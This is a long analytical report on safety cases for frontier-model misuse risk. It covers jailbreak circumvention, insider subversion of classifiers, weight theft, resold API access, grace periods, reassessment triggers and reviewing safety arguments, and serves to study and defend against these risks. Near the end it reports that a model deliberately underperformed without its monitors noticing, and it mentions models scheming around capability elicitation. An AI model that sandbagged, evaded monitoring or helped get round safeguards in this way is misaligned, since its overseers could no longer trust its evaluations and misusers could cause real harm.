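In the worked example, the uplift stays at $2.4 million a year only while getting past the safeguards takes as long as the work itself. If misusers find a way past them that takes only a quarter as long as the work, each month adds 0.16 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 0.1. The yearly risk then rises from $4.8 million to $7.68 million and the uplift from $2.4 million to $5.28 million, well above the $3 million limit. Even a much smaller loss of protection would push the uplift over the limit, which happens once evasion takes less than about 78% as long as the work.

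A safety case therefore has to explain why the safeguards will keep working, or what the developer will do when they stop. Clymer and colleagues include a separate claim that the developer will maintain or improve the safeguards throughout the deployment. They support it with the developer's own procedures and a judgement that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. This is weak evidence for a claim that the rest of the safety case depends on, and it does not cover employees or accidents.

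### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | What happens | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | A user gets harmful help while the safeguards are running | Jailbreak tests before and after release |
| Deactivation | A fault or a wrong setting leaves a safeguard off | Checks on the live product, records of changes and outages |
| Subversion | An insider weakens a safeguard that still appears to work | Staff vetting, approval rules for changes, independent retests |
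| Theft of the weights | Someone copies the model and runs it without safeguards | Penetration tests, audits of who can reach the weights |
| Stolen or resold access | Someone uses an account that belongs to another person | Tests of identity checks, monitoring for unusual use |

Of these failures, deactivation is probably the easiest to check for. The developer can regularly test the live product with requests that a working classifier would block, and raise an alarm if one gets through. It has to test every route to the model, since a classifier that runs in the chat app may be missing from a service for business customers. Anthropic discovered the connection error in its early classifier trial because a tester exploited it, and a misuser would not have reported it.

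Subversion is harder to detect because the logs may look normal. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insider misuse, but an employee who secretly weakens a classifier may never misuse the model personally. Some of the security measures the company lists are more relevant to this problem, including dedicated insider-risk teams and reviews of training data for tampering. A developer could also test for subversion directly by having people who did not build the classifier compare the deployed version with the one the red team attacked.

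### Weight security as a premise

Someone who steals the model's weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither patch the stolen copy nor ban its users. Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security, "Security Level 2+", for all its misuse CCLs. It builds on the second level of a RAND scheme and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The additions may include simulated attacks by capable adversaries and a response team on call at all hours.

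The company gives reasons for not requiring tighter security. It says that in biology, the people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose much threat of theft. In cyber security, it says a well-resourced state might want the model, but automated defences could limit the damage, and tighter security would slow innovation. The argument about biology has a gap, because a more capable group could steal the weights and publish or sell them to novices. These are also statements of policy, so a safety case would have to add evidence that the security works, such as penetration test results.

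A thief could steal a model that its developer never released, so theft may seem out of place in a case for deployment. Google DeepMind deals with this by requiring adequate security for further development as well as for release. A misuse case can then assume the weights are secure, provided it states this assumption openly and points to the evidence for it. The case depends heavily on this assumption. In the worked example, published weights would give every misuser the model without safeguards and raise the uplift to $7.2 million. A one-in-eight chance of this is enough to bring the expected uplift to the limit. If the chance of theft were 3% a year, the cumulative chance would pass one in eight in the fifth year.

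### Access for vetted users, and access that others resell

Some users need the help that safeguards block. Network defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, so several developers offer them versions with fewer restrictions. Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model first to trusted cyber defenders, without the cyber guardrails (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). They get it through the Fairwind Program, a limited-access scheme for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went to vetted defenders first (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*).

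A limited release of this kind reduces the number of people who can look for jailbreaks, and the developer knows who they are. But if a misuser gains access to one of their accounts, that person has no safeguards to evade. If one misuser in eight had such access in the worked example, and the rest faced the ordinary safeguards, the uplift would reach $3 million. The safety case for vetted users therefore needs its own evidence of how the developer checks each organisation, how many people there share access, and how soon the developer would notice a stranger using it. A red team could try to obtain access under false pretences, much as the red team for account bans tries to open new accounts.

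Attackers already use resold access. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a November post in which three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. They said attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorized access to a model's API, the interface through which other software uses the model.

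Resellers weaken both identity checks and account bans. An identity check at sign-up identifies the account holder, who may not be the person sending the requests. A ban closes the reseller's account, but the customer may move to another one within minutes. A developer that adds five hours to its evasion estimate for every ban should therefore check whether misusers can buy access instead, and at what price. It can also look for resellers by finding accounts whose use resembles that of many unrelated people.

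The NCSC's account is good evidence that these markets exist but weaker evidence about catastrophic misuse. The phrase about open models and resellers does not show how many attackers relied on each, or whether any resold access came from a programme for vetted users. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses with tools that gave them speed, thoroughness and low cost, but no capability beyond a typical attacker's reach.

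### Testing after release and correcting the deployment

Clymer and colleagues build their answer to failing safeguards around three policies:

1. The developer tests the model and its safeguards before release, and deploys only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
2. It goes on testing the safeguards for as long as the model is available.
3. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer corrects the deployment within a grace period, which they set at one month.

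The second policy is necessary because any of the model's many users may find a jailbreak and share it. The red team therefore keeps working, for months at a time if necessary, and watches for jailbreaks that other people publish or sell. The developer feeds each result back into the uplift model to keep its risk estimate current. Clymer and colleagues think continuous testing is generally better than testing every few months, because with periodic testing the developer would have to guess how far evasion times had fallen between tests.

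Under the third policy, the developer first tries to repair the safeguards. If that fails, it restricts access to the model. The paper is inconsistent about when the month begins. The outline of the safety case gives the developer a month from "identifying risk increasing towards the threshold". The full version gives it a month from identifying risk *above* the threshold, which would allow the risk to stay too high for weeks. Only the first wording fits the claim that the risk never exceeds the threshold, so a reviewer should check which one a developer has adopted.

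Google DeepMind's process for misuse is looser and sets no deadline for a correction.

### How long the grace period can be

Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards to see whether one month is short enough. In the simulation, attempts at misuse start at random times and last for random periods, and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day. Each person's chance of success follows the curve for the safeguarded model until that day, then switches to the steeper curve for the unsafeguarded model, starting from the progress the person has already made. Averaging many runs shows how the risk changes over time.

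In Clymer and colleagues' example, the risk passes the limit three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that responds within one month stays below it. These numbers illustrate the method and are not findings about any real model. The researchers call the one-month response time arbitrary, and the three months follow from the settings they chose.

The three months run from the day the jailbreak appears, but the grace period starts only when the developer learns of the danger, so the developer has about two months to notice. If testers had a 50% chance each month of discovering a jailbreak that misusers kept secret, the testers would still have a one-in-four chance of missing it after two months.

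The same method gives a less comfortable answer for the worked example. Suppose the risk has levelled off at its usual rate when the safeguards fail, and that any damage happens at the end of an attempt. The uplift, expressed as a yearly rate, then rises as follows:

| Months since the failure | Evasion falls to a quarter of working time | Universal jailbreak, no evasion needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
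| 1 | $3.0 million | $3.4 million |
| 3 | $3.5 million | $4.2 million |
| 6 | $4.2 million | $5.4 million |
| 24 | $5.3 million | $7.2 million |

The uplift rises gradually because someone who finishes a week after the failure has had only one week of better help. It still reaches the $3 million limit exactly one month after the partial failure and about 18 days after the universal jailbreak. A one-month grace period would be too long for the universal jailbreak even if the developer noticed it on the first day.

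The developer has little room below the limit here, because the uplift was already at 80% of it before anything went wrong. If the limit were $5 million, the universal jailbreak would take five months to raise the uplift to that level. A developer that is slow to repair its safeguards can therefore compensate by releasing only when the estimated risk is far below the limit, while one that wants to release close to the limit has to be able to respond in days.

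The simulation assumes that a model with broken safeguards behaves exactly like a model without any, which is cautious, since jailbreaks often make answers worse. It also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt misuse or when. That could easily understate the risk, because news of a working jailbreak may attract people who would otherwise not have tried. If the news doubled the number of attempts in the worked example, the partial failure would eventually produce an uplift of almost $13 million instead of $5.28 million.

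The remaining assumption is that a person's rate of progress depends only on how far they have got and which model they are using. If so, repairing the safeguards returns everyone to the slower rate. But people keep the answers they have already received. The repair would barely slow someone who had collected months' worth of help while the jailbreak worked, and for that person any grace period longer than a day or two would be too long. The developer could check for this by asking experts how much of the help is useful when obtained in advance and how much depends on problems that come up during the work.

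### Where correction comes too late

A grace period can work only if the harm takes longer than the response. Growing a pathogen may take months, but a cyber attack may take less than a working day. Johnson reports that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent, given rudimentary instructions, found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. A month is 480 times as long, though this was an ordinary break-in, far less severe than the harm that a capability threshold describes.

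The safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe does not cover such fast threats. Harm that needs only a few requests poses the same problem, because the misuser may finish before any monitor detects a pattern. In both cases, the safeguards must work against the first attempt, and the safety case should not rely on later repairs. The developer can also withhold the capability from the general public until possible victims have had time to strengthen their defences, but this helps only if they do so. The NCSC thinks standard security practices would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw, but many organisations had still not adopted them.

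The grace period never starts if nobody detects the misuse. Developers do catch some misuse. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, covers operations that Anthropic disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Reports like this show that monitoring works in some cases, but not how many misusers it misses. The NCSC found the new automated attacks easy to detect because they are noisy, but warned that this may change if future tools put more emphasis on stealth. Those attacks are also noisy to the victim rather than the developer, who may learn nothing unless the victim can tell which model the attacker used and reports it.

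A developer can allow for this by assuming a long delay before detection in the simulation. It should also be wary of treating a fall in detected misuse as good news, since it could mean either that fewer people are trying or that more of them are evading detection.

The third policy cannot work for a model whose weights have been released, because the developer cannot recall the model and anyone can remove its safeguards. Loui said that the safeguards on the older open models that attackers were using were "easy to overcome". A case for publishing a dangerous model would therefore need a different argument, for example that the model will help society protect itself. Clymer and colleagues leave such arguments out of their safety case but show where they would fit in the uplift model. Better defences would reduce the damage from an attack or its chance of success, while the effort needed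 to evade safeguards would stay the same. The developer would have to show that these defences will be in place before attackers use the model.

### Making withdrawal believable

For a model that the developer still controls, the rest of the safety case depends on restricting access as a last resort. This is also the step a company will least want to take, for the commercial reasons that Goemans and colleagues raised, especially when customers have built their own services on the model. The evidence of danger will usually be ambiguous too. For example, a red team may find a new jailbreak that raises the estimated risk, but nobody has yet been harmed and a fix seems a few days away.

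A developer's promise to withdraw the model is weak evidence that it would do so. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers run "drills" before release to practise their response. The developer could give its red team a jailbreak to introduce without warning, then record how long the staff took to notice it, agree on a response and protect every product that uses the model. If this took five weeks, the developer could not claim a one-month grace period. The drill should include cutting off access for some real users, because a drill that stops once staff have agreed on a response does not test whether the developer can carry it out.

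The safety case can also specify in advance the risk estimate that triggers a restriction, who has the authority to order it, and the date by which it takes effect if the repair has failed. Staff then have to justify keeping the model available rather than taking it down.

The restriction can be limited to certain users or requests. A developer might block biological questions only for unverified users, or send risky queries to a less capable model, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Fable 5. Smaller steps cost the developer less, so it is more likely to take them early. But they work only if the developer can tell which users and requests are dangerous. If a jailbreak hides the nature of a request, the developer cannot do this and has to choose between restricting the whole model and accepting a risk above its own limit.

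Withdrawing a model can also do harm, because hospitals or network defenders may depend on it, and attackers with open models would keep theirs. Developers therefore have reason to prepare a fallback, such as the previous version, and to tell customers before they sign up that access may end at short notice. A fallback also affects the choice of grace period, because a developer with a tolerable substitute can act on weaker evidence.

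## Updating the case when capabilities change

A safety case can stop being true even if every safeguard still works as well as it did at launch. Its evidence covers one version of a model, with the tools and outside conditions that existed when the developer tested it. This is why Clymer and colleagues call a safety case "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification." Four kinds of change matter most, and they undermine different claims.

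| Change | Claim it undermines | Measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | The tested model and the deployed model are equally capable | Scores of each new version on the same dangerous-capability tests |
| Users get more from the same model through tools, longer computation or better methods | The tests drew out the best performance an attacker could get | Scores of the unchanged model with the newest tools and larger budgets |
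| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) adds or restores abilities | Users get a model with the skills and refusals that the developer tested | Scores and refusal rates of fine-tuned copies |
| Other steps towards harm get easier | The estimates of attempts, damage and the chance of success without the model are still right | Prices of materials and services, numbers of incidents, test results for rival models |

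Retraining is the easiest of these to notice, because the developer does it. Improvements in how people use a model can be just as large and leave no trace in the developer's records. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows the effect of letting a model use more tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The institute's standard cyber tests limit a model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always completed five of the six longest tasks. Without it, the model also completed the sixth on every attempt. In larger simulations, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still improve beyond that. Attackers can afford more tokens as computing gets cheaper, so a model that fails a task at launch may manage it a year later without any new training.

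Fine-tuning can restore an ability that safety training only suppressed, or add one from material that the original training data lacked. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompts and tools, and another for fine-tuning, set at 10% of the computing power used in the original training run. In the sketch, that 10% is 10^25 operations, the amount above which the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that an entire model carries systemic risk. Once the model passes these buffers, the developer has to write a new case. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model has learned, since a short run on well-chosen biology examples could add more danger than a long run on general text. A test of a fine-tuned copy would be a better trigger for requiring a new case.

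A change in the outside world can raise the risk from a model even if the model stays the same. Suppose a new laboratory service performs a difficult step and doubles every attacker's chance of success, with or without the model. In the worked example, the expected damage would double in both cases, so the uplift would double from $2.4 million to $4.8 million a year and exceed the $3 million limit. The uplift can also fall without attacks becoming less likely, such as when a rival releases an equally helpful model.

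### Eight months of cyber tests

UK AISI's 2026 results show how quickly an assessment can become outdated. They come from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model attempts a whole attack.

| Month | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Not solved |
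| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Not solved |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved in every completed run |

According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that the institute thinks would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment, but the institute warned against reading much into this because the model got stuck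 in the ordinary office part of the network.

The warning was justified, because by May the institute had tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) that solved Cooling Tower. A safety case that cited the April failure as evidence that the model could not solve it would have been wrong within weeks, even though the model's name had not changed. AISI concluded that large jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases". The other improvement, from three successes to six on The Last Ones, is weaker evidence, because a gap at least that wide would appear about 37% of the time if both versions were equally good.

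Both of these ranges lacked active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore built harder ones with advice from the NCSC. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network whose security design had passed a review, with no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. Zero Energy also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the result is good evidence of what the models can do but no evidence of how well their safeguards work.

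The December results compare different models, so they do not show that any one model improved. The institute's findings would still support a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot break into a hardened network. But a safety case for Sol also has to estimate what attackers could do without it, and an estimate from July, when OpenAI released Sol, would not have accounted for either Astra model. Tests also become outdated. By December, a developer that had built its warning system around The Last Ones would have had a test that no longer distinguished the strongest models from one another.

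### A doubled capability in the worked example

Suppose the model in the worked example improves, so that each month of work without safeguards adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 0.2. Evading the safeguards still takes as long as the work itself, so each month with the safeguarded model adds 0.2 points instead of 0.1. The expected damage rises from $4.8 million to $9.6 million a year, and the uplift rises from $2.4 million to $7.2 million, which is what the original model's uplift would have been without safeguards. A red team would not detect the change, because the safeguards are as hard to evade as before.

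To get back to the $3 million limit, the developer has to bring the monthly gain down to 0.1125 points. If evasion takes e times as long as the work, then:

> 0.4 / (1 + e) = 0.1125, so e ≈ 2.6

If evading the safeguards for a month's worth of requests took someone a month before, it would now have to take more than two and a half months for the risk to stay below the limit. The original margin was also much thinner than it looked, because a rise of one-eighth in the unsafeguarded model's monthly gain, from 0.2 to 0.225 points, is enough to reach the limit.

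The result depends somewhat on the kind of improvement. The calculation above assumes that each answer becomes more useful. The model might instead halve the time people spend working through the same requests, without making it any faster to get them past the safeguards. Requests that used to take a month of work and a month of evasion would then take half a month of work and still a month of evasion. The monthly gain would be about 0.133 points and the uplift $4 million, which is still too high.

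The uplift climbs faster when the improvement arrives suddenly. If an improvement arrives in one day, for example through a new tool that everyone can download, the monthly gain for people in the middle of an attempt jumps from 0.1 to 0.2 points. A universal jailbreak causes the same jump, so in both cases the uplift passes the limit after about 18 days. Most improvements arrive more gradually, but a developer that checked only twice a year could still exceed its limit for months without knowing.

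### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

A full assessment takes too long to repeat after every small change, so developers need a quicker check. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which are meant to show that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before the next full assessment. It can base these thresholds on test results, expert judgement and other information. The safety buffer is the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL.

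Suppose the CCL corresponds to a score of 60 on some test, models gain about 2 points a month, and the next full assessment is five months away. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 50, and lower to allow for errors in the test. If progress speeds up to 4 points a month, the alert threshold has to drop to 40. A model that scores 45 would then be above the threshold, although it would have been below the old one.

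Google DeepMind says it may run its tests more often or adjust the alert thresholds if the rate of progress makes the buffer inadequate. To know when to do so, it needs a good estimate of that rate. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A buffer for six months of progress would have needed to cover a 1.7-fold increase in task length on the November estimate and a 2.4-fold increase on the February one. The institute's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the newest models complete nearly all the long tasks, so the institute can hardly measure how much longer a task they could complete.

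Anthropic dropped its fixed buffer in October 2024 for a similar reason, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. The first version of its policy, from 2023, had required tests to give warning before a model's effective compute grew sixfold. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.) Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly, but that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

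When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, usually based on safeguards. If they decide that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This change is sensible if the test turned out to be easier than the capability it was meant to detect. But it also lets a company clear an alert without addressing the risk, so a reviewer should ask for the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change.

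### When Google DeepMind reassesses a model

Google DeepMind starts assessing a later version of a model by quickly comparing it with the last version that had a full assessment, so a series of small improvements eventually counts as a large one. After a post-training run (further training that follows the main run), staff examine various checkpoints for changes in capability. They look at the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks, and may run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

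The company then requires another full assessment before an external release only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if the company believes that this "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the risk. Because of the second condition, staff don't have to repeat a biology assessment each time the model gets better at translation. But a narrow gain in biology may not show up on general benchmarks, and it is hard to judge whether a gain undermines the justification if the justification doesn't include a number. A developer that knows it has room for a rise of one-eighth can check a new version against that figure.

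The light tests also don't help with a model that has already crossed a threshold, because Google DeepMind uses them to confirm that a model is still below one. The model in the worked example was dangerous from the start, and no threshold lay between its old capability and its new one, so only the second condition could have prompted a full assessment.

These checks also depend on continued training. If the weights stay the same, no post-training run ends and no new version is released, so nothing in this part of the process triggers a reassessment. Google DeepMind tries to allow for later tools in its original tests, and it monitors its models after release. However, the alert threshold is meant to provide a buffer until the next full assessment, and an unchanged model has none scheduled, so the buffer could run out without anyone testing for it. Version 1.0 of the framework, from 2024,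 was somewhat stricter about timing and aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

### Triggers in Anthropic's policy and the EU Code

Anthropic relies more on scheduled reviews. It publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, so it reviews even models that have not changed. The policy requires the report to include evaluations of each model but sets no limit on how old they can be. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, though it does not define "significantly". Another rule gives the company 30 days to analyse some internal models, but this rule concerns misalignment and automated research and has little bearing on misuse.

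The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering all four changes. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. Google DeepMind's second condition has nearly the same wording. The Code's examples of what could prompt an update include further post-training, access to more tools, more computation during use, new ways of integrating the model into other systems, serious incidents, and better evaluation methods.

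| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Full assessment if both conditions hold | Separate analysis if significantly more capable | Updated report before release if the change undermines the justification |
| Same weights, better tools or longer computation | No specific trigger | Next scheduled Risk Report | Named as grounds for an update |
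| Regular interval | None | Three to six months | Six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions |

For changes that the developer did not make deliberately, the Code requires only an update within a reasonable time. It also exempts a developer from the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed. This exemption is safe only if the developer has checked for such changes. A developer that treats unchanged weights as proof of unchanged capability would skip the update even when capabilities had changed without a change in weights, which is the case the six-monthly schedule is meant to cover.

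Repeating full assessments at short intervals can make them worse. Anthropic found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. In 2024 it moved to a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Its current policy contains neither trigger. This problem applies much less to rerunning one quick test each month, with the newest tools, to find out whether a full assessment is due.

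### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that links the claims in a safety case to measurements and helps staff revise the case. Safety cases in other industries seldom need frequent updates, and people revise them by hand at considerable cost. The approach comes from self-driving cars, where the safety standard UL 4600 recommends "safety performance indicators". Each indicator has a limit, and a value beyond the limit casts doubt on a particular claim. The software flags that claim and the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether the argument still holds. The paper demonstrates the approach on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues.

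In the worked example, the developer could calculate a limit for each indicator. With everything else unchanged, the top-level claim fails if the unsafeguarded model adds more than 0.225 percentage points a month, if evasion takes less than about 78% as long as the work, or if people make more than 12.5 attempts a year. If the first indicator crossed its limit, the software would flag the success curve for the unsafeguarded model, then the uplift estimate, then the claim that uplift is below $3 million. It would not flag the evidence about identity checks.

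Separate limits for each indicator can miss the combined effect of several changes. Suppose the monthly gain rises to 0.216 points, evasion falls to 90% of the working time and attempts rise to 11 a year. None of the three indicators has crossed its limit, but the uplift is now about $3.36 million. The developer should recalculate the whole estimate whenever any indicator moves, and use the separate limits only to decide what needs attention first.

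An indicator can detect only changes that someone thought to measure, and developers cannot directly observe the number of attempts. Limits that are too tight produce so many false alarms that staff may stop investigating them. Cârlan and colleagues also stress that the initial argument must be correct, particularly for severe risks. If the developer overlooked a route to harm in the original case, its software would keep reporting no problems.

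### From a warning to a revised case

A developer could handle a change in capability as follows:

1. Detect the change. One named person reads each indicator after every training run, when a popular new tool appears, and on a fixed date even if nothing seems to have happened.

2. Trace the affected claims. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a rise in capability bears on the claim that the model adds to the harm only by helping novices along one pathway, because it may now help experts or open another route. It also bears on the claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which rests partly on the model being unable to fake good behaviour reliably. The plan for failed safeguards needs another look too. In the worked example, a universal jailbreak for the improved model would eventually raise the uplift to $16.8 million a year, compared with $7.2 million for the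 original, so the old grace period may be too long.

3. Retest the evidence behind those claims, starting with the cheapest test that could settle the matter. Some old results need new grades even if the safeguards have not changed. Testers' answers are scored against what the same model would say without safeguards, so half marks on a much better model may be worth as much to a misuser as full marks on the old one.

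4. Decide on interim limits while the tests run. After retraining, the developer can return to the previous version, and after a problem with fine-tuning, it can suspend that service. If users have found better tools, it can cap how long the model works on one task. A change in the outside world leaves the developer nothing to undo, so it has to restrict access or strengthen the safeguards. In the worked example, it would have to keep about 58% of would-be misusers away from the improved model to get back to the limit. Limits are easiest to impose before release, when no customer loses anything. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic postponed a model in November to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer if it was not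 satisfied with its progress by January.

5. Resubmit the case to whoever approved the original. The new version should give the old and new value of each indicator, list the claims that staff reviewed and left unchanged, and keep the original risk limit unless the developer argues separately for a different one. If the interim limits are still in force, the case should also state which test result would allow the developer to lift them.

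## Looking for weak points in the argument

Whoever receives a safety case has to decide whether to believe it, knowing that the developer who wrote it wants to release the model. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend a systematic search for defeaters, which can attack a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference between them. Take the invented chatbot trial from the start, in which novices with the model planned laboratory work no better than novices with a search engine:

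- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a second trial in which the model helped novices a great deal.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Perhaps the trial was too small to detect a difference.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The trial may have been sound, but it tested only planning, while the claim covers every kind of help.

The reviewer lists the defeaters and marks each as answered, accepted or open. An answered defeater turned out to be wrong, or the developer changed the system or the argument to deal with it. An accepted defeater is a minor doubt that remains, recorded with the name of the person who judged the risk tolerable. An open defeater is unresolved, and in the method that Barrett and colleagues use, it leaves its target and every claim above it unsupported. A developer under pressure may therefore want to move awkward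 doubts from "open" to "accepted", so a reviewer should ask how much each accepted doubt could change the estimated risk.

### Were the testers as capable as real misusers?

Clymer and colleagues support the claim that testers are more competent on average than novice misusers mainly with evidence about hiring, pay and access to information. The developer in their example also promises not to train the safeguards on the testers' queries, except through its ordinary patches. A reviewer could raise three defeaters:

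| Defeater | Target | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have found jailbreaks that the red team missed | The claim | Records of jailbreaks found after earlier releases, including who could have used them |
| The testers built their reputations on older, weaker safeguards | The evidence about hiring | A trial on a system with planted weaknesses |
| Many less capable people may succeed where a few experts fail | The inference that the safeguards are strong | Tests with far more people, and data on how fast the developer blocks shared jailbreaks |

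The first already has some support. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in a classifier system that the bounty hunters had failed to break. This refutes a claim about novices only if novices could copy or buy the experts' methods, so the reviewer has to find out whether they could.

To address the second doubt, whether the testers are skilled enough, staff could plant a weakness that skilled attackers have previously needed about 20 hours to find. If 17 of 20 testers find it within 40 hours, that largely resolves the doubt. If only three do, the developer should hire better testers and stop relying on the original testers' hours as evidence.

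The third defeater can hold even if the claim is true. Suppose each tester has a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month and each misuser has only a 1% chance. The chance that at least one person finds one is 64% among 20 testers but almost 100% among 1,000 misusers. No affordable red team can remove this doubt, so data on how fast the developer blocks shared jailbreaks matter more than further tests.

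Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests compensating for attackers' greater effort by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version that is easier to attack. It also recommends separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. Both measures help, but a developer would still need evidence that the red team's advantages make up for a thousand extra attackers.

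### A procedure and a checklist

Barrett and colleagues adapt Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, and try it on part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The team writing a safety case first builds the strongest argument it can for safety. It then looks for defeaters, for instance by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Next, colleagues who did not work on the case look for defeaters, and then outsiders do. The team revises the case after each round.

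The checklist has four parts:

- **Fallacious reasoning:** Does any evidence assume the conclusion? Do key terms keep the same meaning throughout?
- **Future-related uncertainty:** Could attackers gain new tools, or find uses that the developer never intended?
- **Completeness uncertainty:** Has the team considered interactions with other systems, and do its separate safety cases make compatible assumptions?
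- **Cognitive biases:** Has the team looked for evidence against safety? Did it choose an unusually difficult proxy task, which the model was likely to fail?

By asking the question about key terms, a reviewer would notice if a developer had measured "uplift" as a gain in skill and then compared it with a limit on expected harm. Other questions, such as whether the team has acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable, are too easy to satisfy. The checklist is designed for inability arguments, so a team relying on safeguards would have to add questions, such as whether the tested safeguards match the deployed ones.

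Since a team cannot investigate everything at once, Barrett and colleagues start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that might force the largest changes. They rank the rest with a score:

> priority = (probability that the defeater holds + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

Each term can also have a weight. In the example, the doubt that monitors will detect new kinds of attack in time scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The doubt that managers will follow the shutdown procedure scores 0.85. But the gain in confidence hardly affects the ranking. Even if refuting the first doubt added no confidence, that doubt would still score 1.25 and rank first. Multiplying the probability by the gain, instead of adding them, would avoid this.

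Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely defeaters are to hold by asking 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play various experts and revise their forecasts over up to five rounds. On 100 questions with known answers, the copies' probabilities matched the outcomes better than probabilities from the forecasting site Metaculus. For the cyber template, the copies gave seven of the eight defeaters a 62% to 73% chance of holding. They gave a 19% chance to the eighth, that models might scheme and get around the fine-tuning meant to reveal their abilities.

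Repeated runs gave similar answers, so the method is reproducible, but it may not be accurate because copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. The 19% figure also looks too low for current models, because OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing.

### Why confidence in separate claims is hard to combine

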